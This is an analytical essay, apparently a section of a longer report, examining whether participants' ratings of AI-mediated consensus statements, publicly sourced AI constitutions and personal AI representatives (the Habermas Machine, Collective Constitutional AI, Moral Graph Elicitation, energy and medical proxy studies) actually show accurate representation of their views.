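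The machine's statements averaged 126 words against the mediators' 105, and participants tended to prefer longer statements. But they still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were amateurs who wrote one statement in several minutes, while the machine could choose among 16 drafts in seconds. The machine therefore modestly outperformed amateurs, though its speed would also be an advantage over professionals.

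The critique round also helped. Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. This might have been merely because people tend to value things more after putting effort into them. To check, Tessler and colleagues had 245 further participants write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The participants preferred the statements that took their critiques into account. Everyone had put in the same effort, so effort alone doesn't explain the preference.

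The endorsement question was "do you personally agree with this statement?", which is different from asking whether the statement captures the person's view. A person could agree with every word of a paragraph on medical privacy that leaves out what they care about most, or that contains only claims nobody would dispute.

### Did people change their minds?

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the discussion, so the study, unlike most endorsement tests, can show whether their views changed. Tessler and colleagues measured *group agreement*, the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60.

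Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups went from 22.8% to 38.6%.

In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and group agreement didn't change, so exposure to other views was not enough. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence after human mediators' statements, in the rounds where those won. A joint statement may therefore bring people together whether a machine or a person writes it.

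At the end of each discussion, participants also said whether their view had changed and which text now expressed it best. They reported moving closer to the group in 30.1% of cases and not changing in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the group's final statement over the opinion they had written themselves. The last two figures must overlap, so in at least 26.9% of cases participants reported no change of view but still preferred the machine-written statement to their own.

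The model may have expressed these people's views better than they did in five minutes and 65 words. Their views may also have changed without their noticing, or a longer, more polished text might seem to express almost any view better. The survey can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a person can prefer a model's account of her view to her own without believing that it persuaded her.

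Tessler and colleagues also found that the more strongly someone endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected what the rest of the group had thought at the start. They take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground helps people shift their positions. An equally possible explanation is that people who had already shifted were more willing to endorse the statement.

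The largest movements came in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to be representative of the UK population. They discussed nine questions over three weeks, and on five of them opinion tended to move the same way in different groups:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
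| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is firmer for prisons and asylum than for the other three. Opinion on Brexit didn't move at all.

The researchers tested whether the machine's statements had swayed people by leaning one way, and found no significant link between how often a group's statements leaned towards a position and how many members moved to it. That counts against the simplest kind of bias, but the test measured which side a statement was on, not how persuasively it argued. Every group in the assembly also used the machine, so some of the movement may have come just from thinking about the questions. Support for easier asylum crossed the halfway mark during the assembly, so anyone who wants to know what the public thinks about asylum would have to choose between the earlier and later figures.

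### What happened to minority views?

Most groups disagreed at the start, with a majority and a minority in 803 of 1,047 discussions. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%, so people moved more often towards the majority than the minority.

By the researchers' measure, the statements gave minority opinions at least as much weight as the minority's share of the group. The researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree", then calculated how much of a statement's position came from minority members. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, presumably because people in the minority had more to object to.

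The measure is rough. The position it gave people's written opinions explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed. It also records which way a statement leans, but not whose reasons the statement gives. A statement could be exactly halfway between Mara and her opponents and still justify its position in a way she finds callous.

### Why being liked is weak evidence

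The Habermas Machine uses participants' ratings at every stage. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings. The machine then keeps the draft it predicts the group will like most. If the group votes on four statements, each selected from 16 drafts, the winner has been selected from 64. The main measure of success is also how much the group likes the winning statement.

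A person can like a statement because it captures her view, but also because it is well written, friendly or too vague for her to object to. Suppose her liking is the sum of two independent scores, one for how well a draft captures her view and one for its appeal on other grounds, and each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-liked of 16 drafts will then be about 2.5 points above the average draft. Half of that gain comes from capturing her view better and half from appeal on other grounds.

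If appeal varies twice as much from draft to draft, the winner will be about 4 points above average, but only 0.8 of those points will come from capturing her view, compared with 1.25 before. She will like this winner more than the earlier one, even though it represents her less well. We can't tell this from her rating, because it combines appeal with how well the draft captures her view, and the machine selected for that total.

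Picking the best-liked draft still helps in both cases, since it captures her view better than an average draft does, but nobody can tell from the rating how much better. Real ratings do test the *predictions*. If the smaller model had been wrong about what people like, participants would have rated its choices no higher than a random draft.

One experiment in Generative social choice lacked even that check. Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four from their participants and had GPT-4o write consensus statements for each. A statement won if the lowest rating it would get from the group was higher than the lowest rating that any of the four members' own statements would get. It would win 20% of the time by chance. A single attempt won 61.1% of the time, and the best of four attempts won 79.0%.

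No participant rated these new statements. GPT-4o's predicted ratings determined both which of the four attempts was chosen and whether it won. If GPT-4o overrates a draft, that draft is more likely to be chosen, and the same error then raises its score. Some of the rise from 61.1% to 79.0% may therefore be prediction error, and some may be due to the statements' appeal. The rest is a real improvement, but the experiment can't show how large it is.

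A more independent check is to ask people outside the group about qualities the system was not built to maximise. Tessler and colleagues had 155 outside raters compare the machine's statements with those written by the amateur human mediators. The raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's lead therefore came from qualities that make a text easy to like. The published article's opening summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, which is hard to reconcile with the raters' judgments.

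### Agreement, or a wording everyone can accept?

Several critics have similarly questioned what the Habermas Machine achieves. A December 2024 article in Communications of the ACM objects that the study did not measure whether participants came to understand or respect each other, and asks whether the machine merely finds "a linguistic compromise". *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls the result "underdetermined" because you would expect high rankings whether people had reasoned their way to common ground or the machine had found a framing that nobody minded.

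The changes in position are some evidence against the second explanation, since bland wording alone would not have changed people's answers to a separate question. But they don't show that reasoning caused the changes. *The Deliberative Deficit* recommends a measure like the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether people who share underlying considerations also favour the same policies. If a group's members agree on a policy but still disagree as much as before about the reasons for it, they may not agree on the next case.

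Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because they think a fair process produced it, even when it doesn't entirely match their view. They see this as a legitimate kind of common ground, and it probably is for a group that has to act together. But such endorsements are not evidence that the statement captures anyone's opinion.

People may also misjudge the process, as Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may trust the machine because they see it as objective, without understanding design choices such as how it combines rankings or how its developers tuned the models.

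Those choices can decide who gets represented. Suppose Mara and four others discuss whether a chatbot should alert the licensing agency about drivers like the man with epilepsy, and only Mara is against it. Draft A supports alerts, and the Habermas Machine predicts that the others will rate it 6 out of 7 and Mara will rate it 1. Draft B allows an alert only if the man's own doctor agrees, and everyone would rate it 4. The machine holds an election, which A wins four votes to one. Generative social choice, if it were writing one statement for these five people, would pick B because its lowest rating is 4, while A's is 1. Neither rule is more objective, and someone who assumed that "the algorithm" had found the group's true common ground might rate either draft more highly than she would if she knew that the result depended on the rule.

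Knowing that an algorithm was involved could also have lowered participants' ratings, because some people dislike the idea of a computer writing political statements, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings may include some trust in the algorithm or some aversion to it, and it is hard to say which was stronger. Researchers could find out by showing the same statement to different people under different labels.

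*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from the criticisms that endorsement is not enough, and that participants should also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. Some of the machine's designers have since suggested a similar step, which is to show people the rankings the model predicts for them so that they can correct it. Mara would then see that the machine had predicted she would give Draft A a 1, and that A had won anyway.

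## What have people endorsed in collective constitution projects?

Several projects have asked the public to write or approve a constitution for a language model. Approving a constitution differs from rating a statement about abortion or asylum, because developers still have to train a model on the text, and the model then judges cases that the people who approved the text never saw. Most of the projects did not ask whether people also approved of the model's judgments.

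### Voting on rules for a chatbot

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained what they believe was the first language model to follow principles chosen by the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the project together. They recruited 1,002 American adults and told them that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants used Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add their own statements.

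Each person voted on about 34 statements, and nobody voted on the whole constitution, which the researchers put together afterwards. Polis had sorted participants into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other group that agreed. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, which is the score it would get if 85% of each group agreed. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

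They also removed some statements before the vote, including "The AI should report illegal activity", because rewriting a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. That was reasonable at the time, but it meant participants never voted on the proposal closest to Mara's case, where the question is whether a chatbot should alert the authorities.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. One had the public's, and the other had the one Anthropic was already using for Claude. They compared the models on:

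- general knowledge and school mathematics, where the two did equally well;
- a test for social stereotypes, where the public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions;
- a test of how closely a model's answers to opinion surveys resemble those of Americans;
- the choices of hired raters, who talked to two models at once and found them about equally helpful.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these evaluations measures whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this. The 1,002 contributors didn't judge the model's behaviour, since the raters came from a separate data-labelling platform.

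The researchers looked at some responses themselves. The public's model tended to agree when shown principles that appeared only in the public's constitution. But agreeing with a principle is as easy for a model as it is for a person, so the models' answers to "Was the moon landing faked?" are more informative. The public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Explaining the evidence fits a constitution that stresses objectivity, though the researchers didn't ask participants whether this was what they had in mind.

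In the survey test, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points *less* like the public's, across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. Participants may have wanted it to decline, since a person can hold strong views on abortion and still prefer a chatbot that gives no opinion on it. The test measures only whether a model's answers resemble people's, not whether the model behaves as they want.

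### Confirming a value card

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argued that statements like these are too vague to guide a model. With funding from OpenAI, they tried to obtain something more specific from 500 Americans. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. The process, called Moral Graph Elicitation, then had three steps:

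1. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If the participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked for a personal story or a role model.
2. GPT-4 wrote a *value card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant could have it changed until satisfied.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. The participant read three of them and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

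The votes produced a "moral graph" of 85 values joined by 100 arrows. Each arrow points from one value to another that most voters considered wiser in a particular context.

The paper reports that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. This figure appears to come from the survey question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you ..." Participants answered from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. A participant could sincerely answer 5 without knowing what ChatGPT would tell the girl.

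The paper also reports that 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair. The researchers showed participants their own card and two neighbouring ones, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes what seems to be the same result as 89% of participants endorsing the winning value *ahead of their own*. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can think their value was placed fairly and still prefer it to the winning one. Participants also saw only three of the 85 cards, which is little basis for judging the whole graph.

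GPT-4 wrote nearly all the text on the value cards that people confirmed. People could edit their cards, and many probably did recognise themselves in them. But confirming a polished card is easier than writing one, and the model's wording may have anchored their answers. The researchers later merged cards that seemed to express the same value, and 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well. Either the merging was very accurate, or people will accept a card that is roughly right. Asking some participants to confirm a stranger's card would have helped to show which explanation was right.

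The stories raise a similar problem. The researchers had GPT-4 make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a participant who said yes may have been responding to the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues concede they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by showing other participants an equally convincing story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction.

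Participants also chose which cards from a mixture would be wise to apply to their question. They chose cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for a different question 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. Another explanation is that the cards were broad enough to sound wise for any question.

One participant's first reply to the girl's question was "Don't do it. Life is sacred to God", followed by a warning that she would be committing murder. After the interview, this person's card joined a branch of the graph in which the winning value is "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that value, ChatGPT should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience, so it could support her decision to have an abortion if her conscience allowed it. The participant's first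 reply was an independent rating of this case, made before GPT-4 had written any card. The project collected such replies from everyone, so the researchers could have had a model answer the girl using the winning values and compared its answer with those replies.

The project's first public report, *OpenAI x DFT*, acknowledges that people who had endorsed their cards might not endorse a model trained on them, and that nobody had used such a model. It adds that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked.

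### One principle at a time, or all ten?

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) compared two constitutions of ten principles each. A language model inferred the first from people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. For the second, it drew five principles from the reasons people gave for such choices and five from what PRISM participants said they wanted from AI in general.

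In one survey, 51 people read both constitutions and said which they preferred for themselves and for governing AI in the United States. In another, 50 people each judged six individual principles, three from each constitution, without seeing the rest. The researchers also trained a small language model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

| | Reasons and general values | Choices alone |
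|---|---|---|
| Preferred for personal use | 41 people | 10 people |
| Preferred for governing AI | 40 people | 10 people |
| Agreement with single principles, personal use (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 4.57 |
| Agreement with single principles, governing AI (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 4.44 |
| Model's responses containing harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |

When people saw both constitutions in full, about 80% preferred the one based on reasons and values to the one based on choices alone. When people saw one principle at a time, they liked both sets very much and almost equally. The clearest difference was that they rated the principles based on choices alone as slightly fairer.

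This is probably because people can't see what a list leaves out when they read only one item. Hardly anyone objects to a principle about giving clear answers, but someone who reads ten principles, most of them about style, may wonder why none cover safety. One participant preferred the constitution based on reasons and values because it was the only one that addressed false or harmful information.

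The last row of the table is the most worrying. If a developer had asked people only about single principles, the two sets would have seemed equally good, yet one produced a model that made harmful suggestions over three times as often. This result comes from a single small model. The researchers classified the responses themselves and chose not to show them to participants because many of the prompts were highly toxic. The survey participants therefore approved principles and constitutions without judging the models' behavior.

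Bell and colleagues call their constitutions candidates and don't treat the survey as ratifying them. They say developers should check with the people affected before training a model on one.

### Tom agrees with Mara's principle

Mara wrote that a chatbot should respect people's privacy unless someone could be badly hurt. Suppose Tom, also invented, reads her sentence in a survey and strongly agrees. Both then consider the man who has stopped taking his epilepsy medicine but still drives.

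This time, suppose Mara would alert no one. She takes "could be badly hurt" to mean that serious harm is likely and imminent, and nobody knows whether or when this man will have another seizure. Tom would alert the licensing agency because he takes the same words to cover any serious risk, and a seizure on a motorway is certainly one. If the model alerts the agency, it follows the principle as Tom understands it, but not as Mara does.

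Mara and Tom might still disagree after agreeing on a definition. Perhaps both would accept alerts if they made the roads safer, but Mara expects patients to stop telling chatbots about their seizures and Tom expects them to keep doing so. Rewording the principle can't settle a disagreement about how patients behave. Tom may also hold a second principle that he never mentioned because the survey didn't ask, such as that people should answer for the risks they impose on others.

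Suppose 95 out of 100 people accept Mara's sentence, but those 95 split 48 to 47 over the driver. The survey would show 95% agreement with the principle, even though about half of the people who accepted it would reject whichever verdict the model gave.

Abstract principles get this kind of support partly because readers can supply their own meaning, and partly because the principles don't mention what anyone would have to give up. Some of the support may also consist of non-attitudes, since people can tick "agree" without thinking. The way a project selects principles can make this worse. Huang and colleagues kept the statements that both opinion groups liked, so a statement that clearly favored one side of a divisive case would probably have failed. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the public's constitution included an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities".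 Nobody could oppose that instruction, and it wouldn't help a model with the driver.

Klingefjord and colleagues' own project also relied on abstraction. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but they agree much more about what it should take into account. That is probably true, and it may help people who disagree about abortion to respect each other, but the model still has to choose what to say to the girl who asks about it.

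Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept a principle but disagree about how to implement it. They also note that their method left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour before the vote, so that they can connect a principle with its results.

Language models also disagree about what principles imply. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying lists of principles that models had inferred from people's choices. In one, a model read the whole list and chose between two responses. In the other, a model decided which response each principle favoured, and the response favoured by more principles won. The two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

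Even when two different models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured only 73% of the time. The same model agreed with itself 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement came from inconsistency within models rather than differences between them. Rewriting the principles for clarity raised agreement between the two methods to 78%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it. By that standard, people who approve a constitution without knowing which model will apply it have approved only part of the system.

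### Comparing the rules with people's own rankings

OpenAI's collective alignment project of August 2025 comes closest to a prediction test of a whole rulebook, the Model Spec. Participants ranked responses by their own preferences without reviewing the Model Spec, and GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses by applying it. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time. That figure probably counts pairs of responses, in which case random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time.

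People judged the cases themselves, which avoids the problem with Tom and Mara. Their judgments also show where the public disagrees with the rules. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A vote on whether a chatbot should be fair and objective would probably not have revealed them.

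The 80% doesn't show how much the rules contributed. OpenAI points out that GPT-5 had already been trained on human preference data, and this probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. It might have predicted people's rankings nearly as well without the rules. OpenAI could check by having the model rank the responses again with no Model Spec, and once more with a Spec that differs on the contested points. If all three scores were close to 80%, the test would mostly be measuring GPT-5's general ability to predict what people like.

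In one version of its process for finding changes to the rules, OpenAI kept those that brought GPT-5's rankings closer to the participants'. A change can fit the existing rankings by luck, so a fair test of the revised rules would need new rankings.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback in which the company is investing. Its follow-up study, CoVal, collected new rankings, but used them to test a different kind of text. Hitzig and colleagues gathered criteria that each apply to a single prompt. For example, when a manager wants to avoid hiring women, one criterion is that the response should warn him about the legal penalties for discrimination. This leaves much less to interpretation than a principle about fairness does.

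For the test, 982 people ranked three responses to each prompt they saw, and the researchers scored each response by the criteria it met. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching its order for about 75% of pairs.

A little over 60% is lower than OpenAI's earlier 80%, but this test was harder. In the earlier study, OpenAI had written most of the responses to express different opinions. Here, two of the three responses were rewrites of the third, which had been the crowd's favourite in the original study, so people often had little reason to prefer one over another. People also disagree with one another, so a single score can't match them all.

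The scores predicted the choices of the 297 newcomers about as well as those of the 685 people who had helped to set the criteria. This is encouraging for anyone who wants criteria that also work for people who didn't write them. It also means that helping to set the criteria did little to make the verdicts fit participants' own preferences better than newcomers' preferences.

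## Do people judge their own AI representative accurately?

The people who approved constitutions approved general rules, but a person who approves an AI representative is trusting a model to keep giving verdicts in her name, often on cases she will never see. Her opinion of it is a useful check only if people tend to rate accurate representatives more highly than inaccurate ones. Finding out requires running both tests on the same people, which few researchers have done. Fell did so in a 2026 study of home energy use.

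### Twelve people and their energy agents

Fell recruited 12 people in the UK from an online survey panel, choosing them to vary in age, gender, home technology and experience with AI. Each answered a long survey about their values, personality, home and household. GPT-5, running in Microsoft's Copilot, turned each person's answers into a description of them, which became the prompt for their representative.

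In an hour-long video interview, participants corrected the description and added what they thought it lacked. Many of the corrections toned down compliments. One participant wanted it to include that she would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows". Participants then answered three energy scenarios aloud and read their representative's answers to them. If an answer was badly wrong, the system used the participant's comments to rewrite the description, and the representative answered again.

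Afterwards, participants answered a survey with five new scenarios, and Fell had their representatives answer the same scenarios separately. The survey also asked participants whether their representative did a good job of representing their preferences. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed.

The representatives did much worse on the prediction test. Some took the same side as their person on every new scenario, but at least one took a different side nearly every time. Ten people gave the same top rating, so the ratings can't have been much help in identifying which representatives were accurate.

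Participants never saw their representative's answers to the new scenarios, so they judged it by the interview. They may have been right about the answers they had read.

Twelve people is a very small sample. Even if Fell had drawn them at random, 10 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share from about 52% to 98%. Fell treats the numbers as patterns in this group and does not generalise from them.

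### What did the representatives get wrong?

People sometimes chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, but their representatives never did. The representatives were also more likely to support or oppose a proposal strongly. During the interviews, one participant had described her view of a scheme to cap people's power use as a "50/50 grey area", but her representative said the scheme should be allowed as long as people could opt out.

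The representatives also resembled each other far more than the people did. When a scenario required a number, people's answers varied widely, while the representatives' clustered around the midpoint of the scale. In their rationales, the representatives appealed to principles such as choice and transparency, whereas people talked about particular relatives or watching a TV show. Similarly, in one of the studies in Peng and colleagues' *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the digital twins' average scores were close to those of their human counterparts, but individual scores varied less among the twins than among the people.

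As with the moral dilemmas from Reddit, the models did well when people agreed with one another and badly when they didn't. Fell observes that the representatives were most accurate when their descriptions made the least difference.

One scenario proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their representative took opposite sides, the representative was in favour and the person was against. People worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the representatives' answers focused on the benefits to the grid. The interviews had not covered cars, so the representatives had no specific information to use and probably gave much the same answer for everyone. An energy company that consulted these representatives instead of the people would have overestimated support for slower charging.

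Correcting a representative could fix one answer without capturing the view behind it, so it didn't always help with the next case. In the interviews, every representative initially favoured a social tariff, which gives cheaper energy to households that struggle with their bills. Some participants disagreed, but their representatives kept supporting the tariff until their descriptions explicitly said that the person preferred other kinds of help. In the later survey, one corrected representative opposed a proposal involving social tariffs, but the person was neutral.

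Some of the mismatches were less serious than they look. One participant opposed a proposal because, without fail-safes, "a sick child may not be able to get warm". The representative supported the same proposal but called for strong safeguards. Their rationales raised a similar concern, though their verdicts were opposite. If a study had recorded only the rationales, this case might have counted as a success.

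### Why were participants so pleased?

Fell thinks that helping to build a representative can act as an "overtrust engine", and suggests several reasons.

The first is that testing usually ended once the representative agreed with the participant, either immediately or after the participant had the description revised. Most people therefore left the interview having seen their representative succeed, and nothing in the process had shown them where it might fail.

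The *Barnum effect*, the tendency to accept a vague description as a good account of oneself in particular, may have added to this. In the classic demonstration, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students identical personality assessments that they thought were individual, and they rated the accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. Abstract rationales would be prone to this effect. Suppose a representative says that a chatbot should take privacy seriously but also protect the public. Mara and Tom could both feel understood, even though she would alert no one about the driver with epilepsy and he would alert the licensing agency. Fell's participants had an additional reason to think the answers were personal, since they had watched their own details go into the description.

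People also tend to value things more when they have helped make them, which psychologists call the *IKEA effect*. Participants seemed excited when their representative agreed with them and disappointed when it didn't, so its successes may have been more memorable than its failures. Fell had no comparison like the one Tessler and colleagues used to rule out an effect of effort.

Finally, people like to look good. One participant thought a social tariff should be cheaper only at certain times of day, partly to discourage people from sitting and watching TV all day. The representative contradicted this with a kinder opinion, saying that struggling households might find it hard to change when they use power. The participant conceded the point, and then said the representative had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

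Four participants called their representative's responses "better" than their own, sometimes just because they were more concise. Another participant, who had opposed automatic control of appliances, realised after reading his representative's answer that he objected only to control by an outside company and would be happy to use smart controls himself. He seems to have come to understand his own view better, while the participant who changed course on the tariff may have been embarrassed. The survey's question about how well the representative did can't distinguish these two cases.

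Fell also cautions that people's own answers are not a fixed standard on a topic as unfamiliar as charging cars when the wind drops. Fell asked each question only once, so the study could not measure how consistently people answer, and some of the mismatches must be ordinary variation in their answers. But such variation is unlikely to explain why 12 representatives never chose the neutral option. Participants could not have noticed this, because each saw only one representative.

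### Accepting the opposite verdict

An earlier study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), gives a clearer count of how often people endorse a verdict that contradicts their own. It tested an AI representative for medical decisions that a patient is too ill to make. The 15 participants were all over 40, most had personal or family experience of serious illness, and six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

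Participants told the system what mattered to them, such as independence or avoiding suffering, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they first chose whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped, and then saw the verdict and rationale of the representative, which ran on GPT-4o. They could respond to its decision with "Yes, this aligns with what I would want" or "No, I would choose something different".

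Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the representative in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. That is the result of the endorsement test. The individual choices, which they also publish, give the result of the prediction test:

| | Endorsed the verdict | Rejected the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict matched the person's own choice** | 56 | 0 |
| **Verdict contradicted the person's own choice** | 9 | 10 |

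The representative correctly predicted 56 of the 75 choices, or 75%. Participants endorsed every verdict that matched their choice, and 9 of the 19 that didn't. In at least four of those nine cases, the person had just refused CPR in a scenario where chemotherapy had left them bedbound, but the representative recommended CPR.

Even 75% is less impressive than it seems, because a program that gave everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices (71%). The program would have needed hindsight to know which answers were most common. Still, the participants' stated values added little to the score. Sim and colleagues cite earlier research in which human proxies got patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases, though that research covered other patients and decisions.

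The nine endorsements surprised the researchers, who took them as a sign that the representative had influenced people. They may be right, but the study had no group that saw the verdict without the rationale, and none that answered the question again without seeing either. Some people may have been nearly undecided. One participant also gave three of the nine endorsements, so they do not represent nine different people changing their minds about resuscitation.

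### Do side-by-side comparisons make people more careful?

Fell's participants had nothing to compare the representative's later answers with. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, 88 crowd workers answered survey questions themselves and then saw their digital twin's answers. They saw only the twin's high-confidence answers, which differed from their own by about a point on average on the seven-point scale.

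About 61% of the workers said that the twin's answers often aligned with their choices, and another 32% said they sometimes did. That seems fair for a twin that tended to be about a point off. Only 5.7% trusted it fully, far below the ten out of 12 who strongly agreed, and 25% didn't trust it at all. The workers may have been more cautious because they had compared many of the twin's answers with their own, or because they hadn't spent an hour improving it. They were also answering a different question, since a person can think a twin is usually right and still not want it working unsupervised. The paper doesn't report whether workers with more accurate twins trusted them more, which would be the most direct evidence that people can judge their own.

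A blind comparison keeps people from favouring a representative because it is their own. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people in their twenties chat with an AI companion over several weeks. The participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about their values, and a model filled in the same questionnaire on their behalf using only the chats. They then saw two charts of their values, one from each set of answers, without knowing which was which.

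Fifteen of the 20 participants thought the chart based on their own answers described them better than the model's chart did, compared with ten expected from guessing. The model tended to exaggerate how much people valued independence and understate how much they valued tradition. By the end of the study, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Only five had preferred the model's chart, so at least eight of the 13 were convinced even though they had found the model's account of their own values less accurate.

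### 746 people and no check on accuracy

The largest of these studies, by Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, came from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. Its 746 American participants each helped to divide a budget among four priorities for AI policy. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for theirs. Everyone tried three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

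- *Direct discussion:* the participant debated the budget with four AI agents playing members of the public and other interested parties.
- *AI representative:* an agent asked the participant three questions and then took their place in the debate.
- *Single AI:* one model interviewed the participant, read mock interviews with four invented people and set the budget by itself.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. According to the paper's summary, representatives recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches a questionnaire given after each process, but on the 1 to 10 comparison they recovered only a little over half. The "direct" discussion had no other humans in it. When participants compared having a representative with an imagined discussion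 among humans, they were evenly split.

Participants generally said that their representative had been accurate and had not said things they wouldn't say. But sounding like the participant in this setting took much less extrapolation than judging a new case. The representative spoke three times, mostly in messages of 5 to 15 words, shortly after interviewing the person, and was instructed never to attribute views to people that they hadn't expressed.

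Perceived accuracy also explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between taking part directly and having a representative. Some people wanted to be in the discussion themselves, and one complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Another, however, found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in the direct discussion. Satisfaction is therefore not a reliable measure of accuracy, because someone can be represented perfectly and still resent being left out.

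The researchers gave each AI representative a random cooperativeness score, and told highly cooperative ones that they could openly change position. One participant felt that their representative "was steamrolled". People with less cooperative representatives liked being represented more, compared with taking part themselves. This suggests they valued an advocate who held firm, whether or not they would have done so themselves.

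In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants divided the budget on their own before and after each process, but the paper reports no comparison between those divisions and what their representatives argued for. Its only evidence of the representatives' accuracy comes from asking participants. The first division was also not a fully independent check, because the interviewing agent's prompt included the participant's answers to the earlier survey. A future study could withhold those answers, ask each representative to divide the budget as its person would, and compare the result with the person's own division.

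It would then have to specify which of the person's answers to use. Participants' own allocations moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and 13.9 points when they had a representative. A representative that exactly reproduced someone's original budget would typically have been about 14 points off their final one. The difference between the two processes was statistically significant, but no group divided the budget twice with nothing in between. Some of the movement may therefore be ordinary inconsistency in how people turn vague priorities into percentages.

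In an earlier experiment, the researchers compared policies with the wishes of simulated people. Language models played invented characters, whose representatives wrote rules for groups of AI agents working together. The characters rated how well the rules represented their perspective, from 1 to 5. On average, they gave 4.65 to their own group's rules and 3.97 to rules from a group in which they had no representative. The second figure is more informative because it shows how high ratings can be when nobody represented the rater. The characters were so easily satisfied by written policies that the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. Real people may be harder to please, but researchers can't tell unless they also ask people to rate a contrasting verdict.

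### Does silence mean approval?

Most of Fell's participants were willing to consent in general to others using their representative, as long as they were told about particular uses and could opt out. This arrangement relies on people noticing when a representative gets them wrong and doing something about it. *Habermolt*, a public website where AI representatives debate on behalf of their users, offers some evidence on whether people do.

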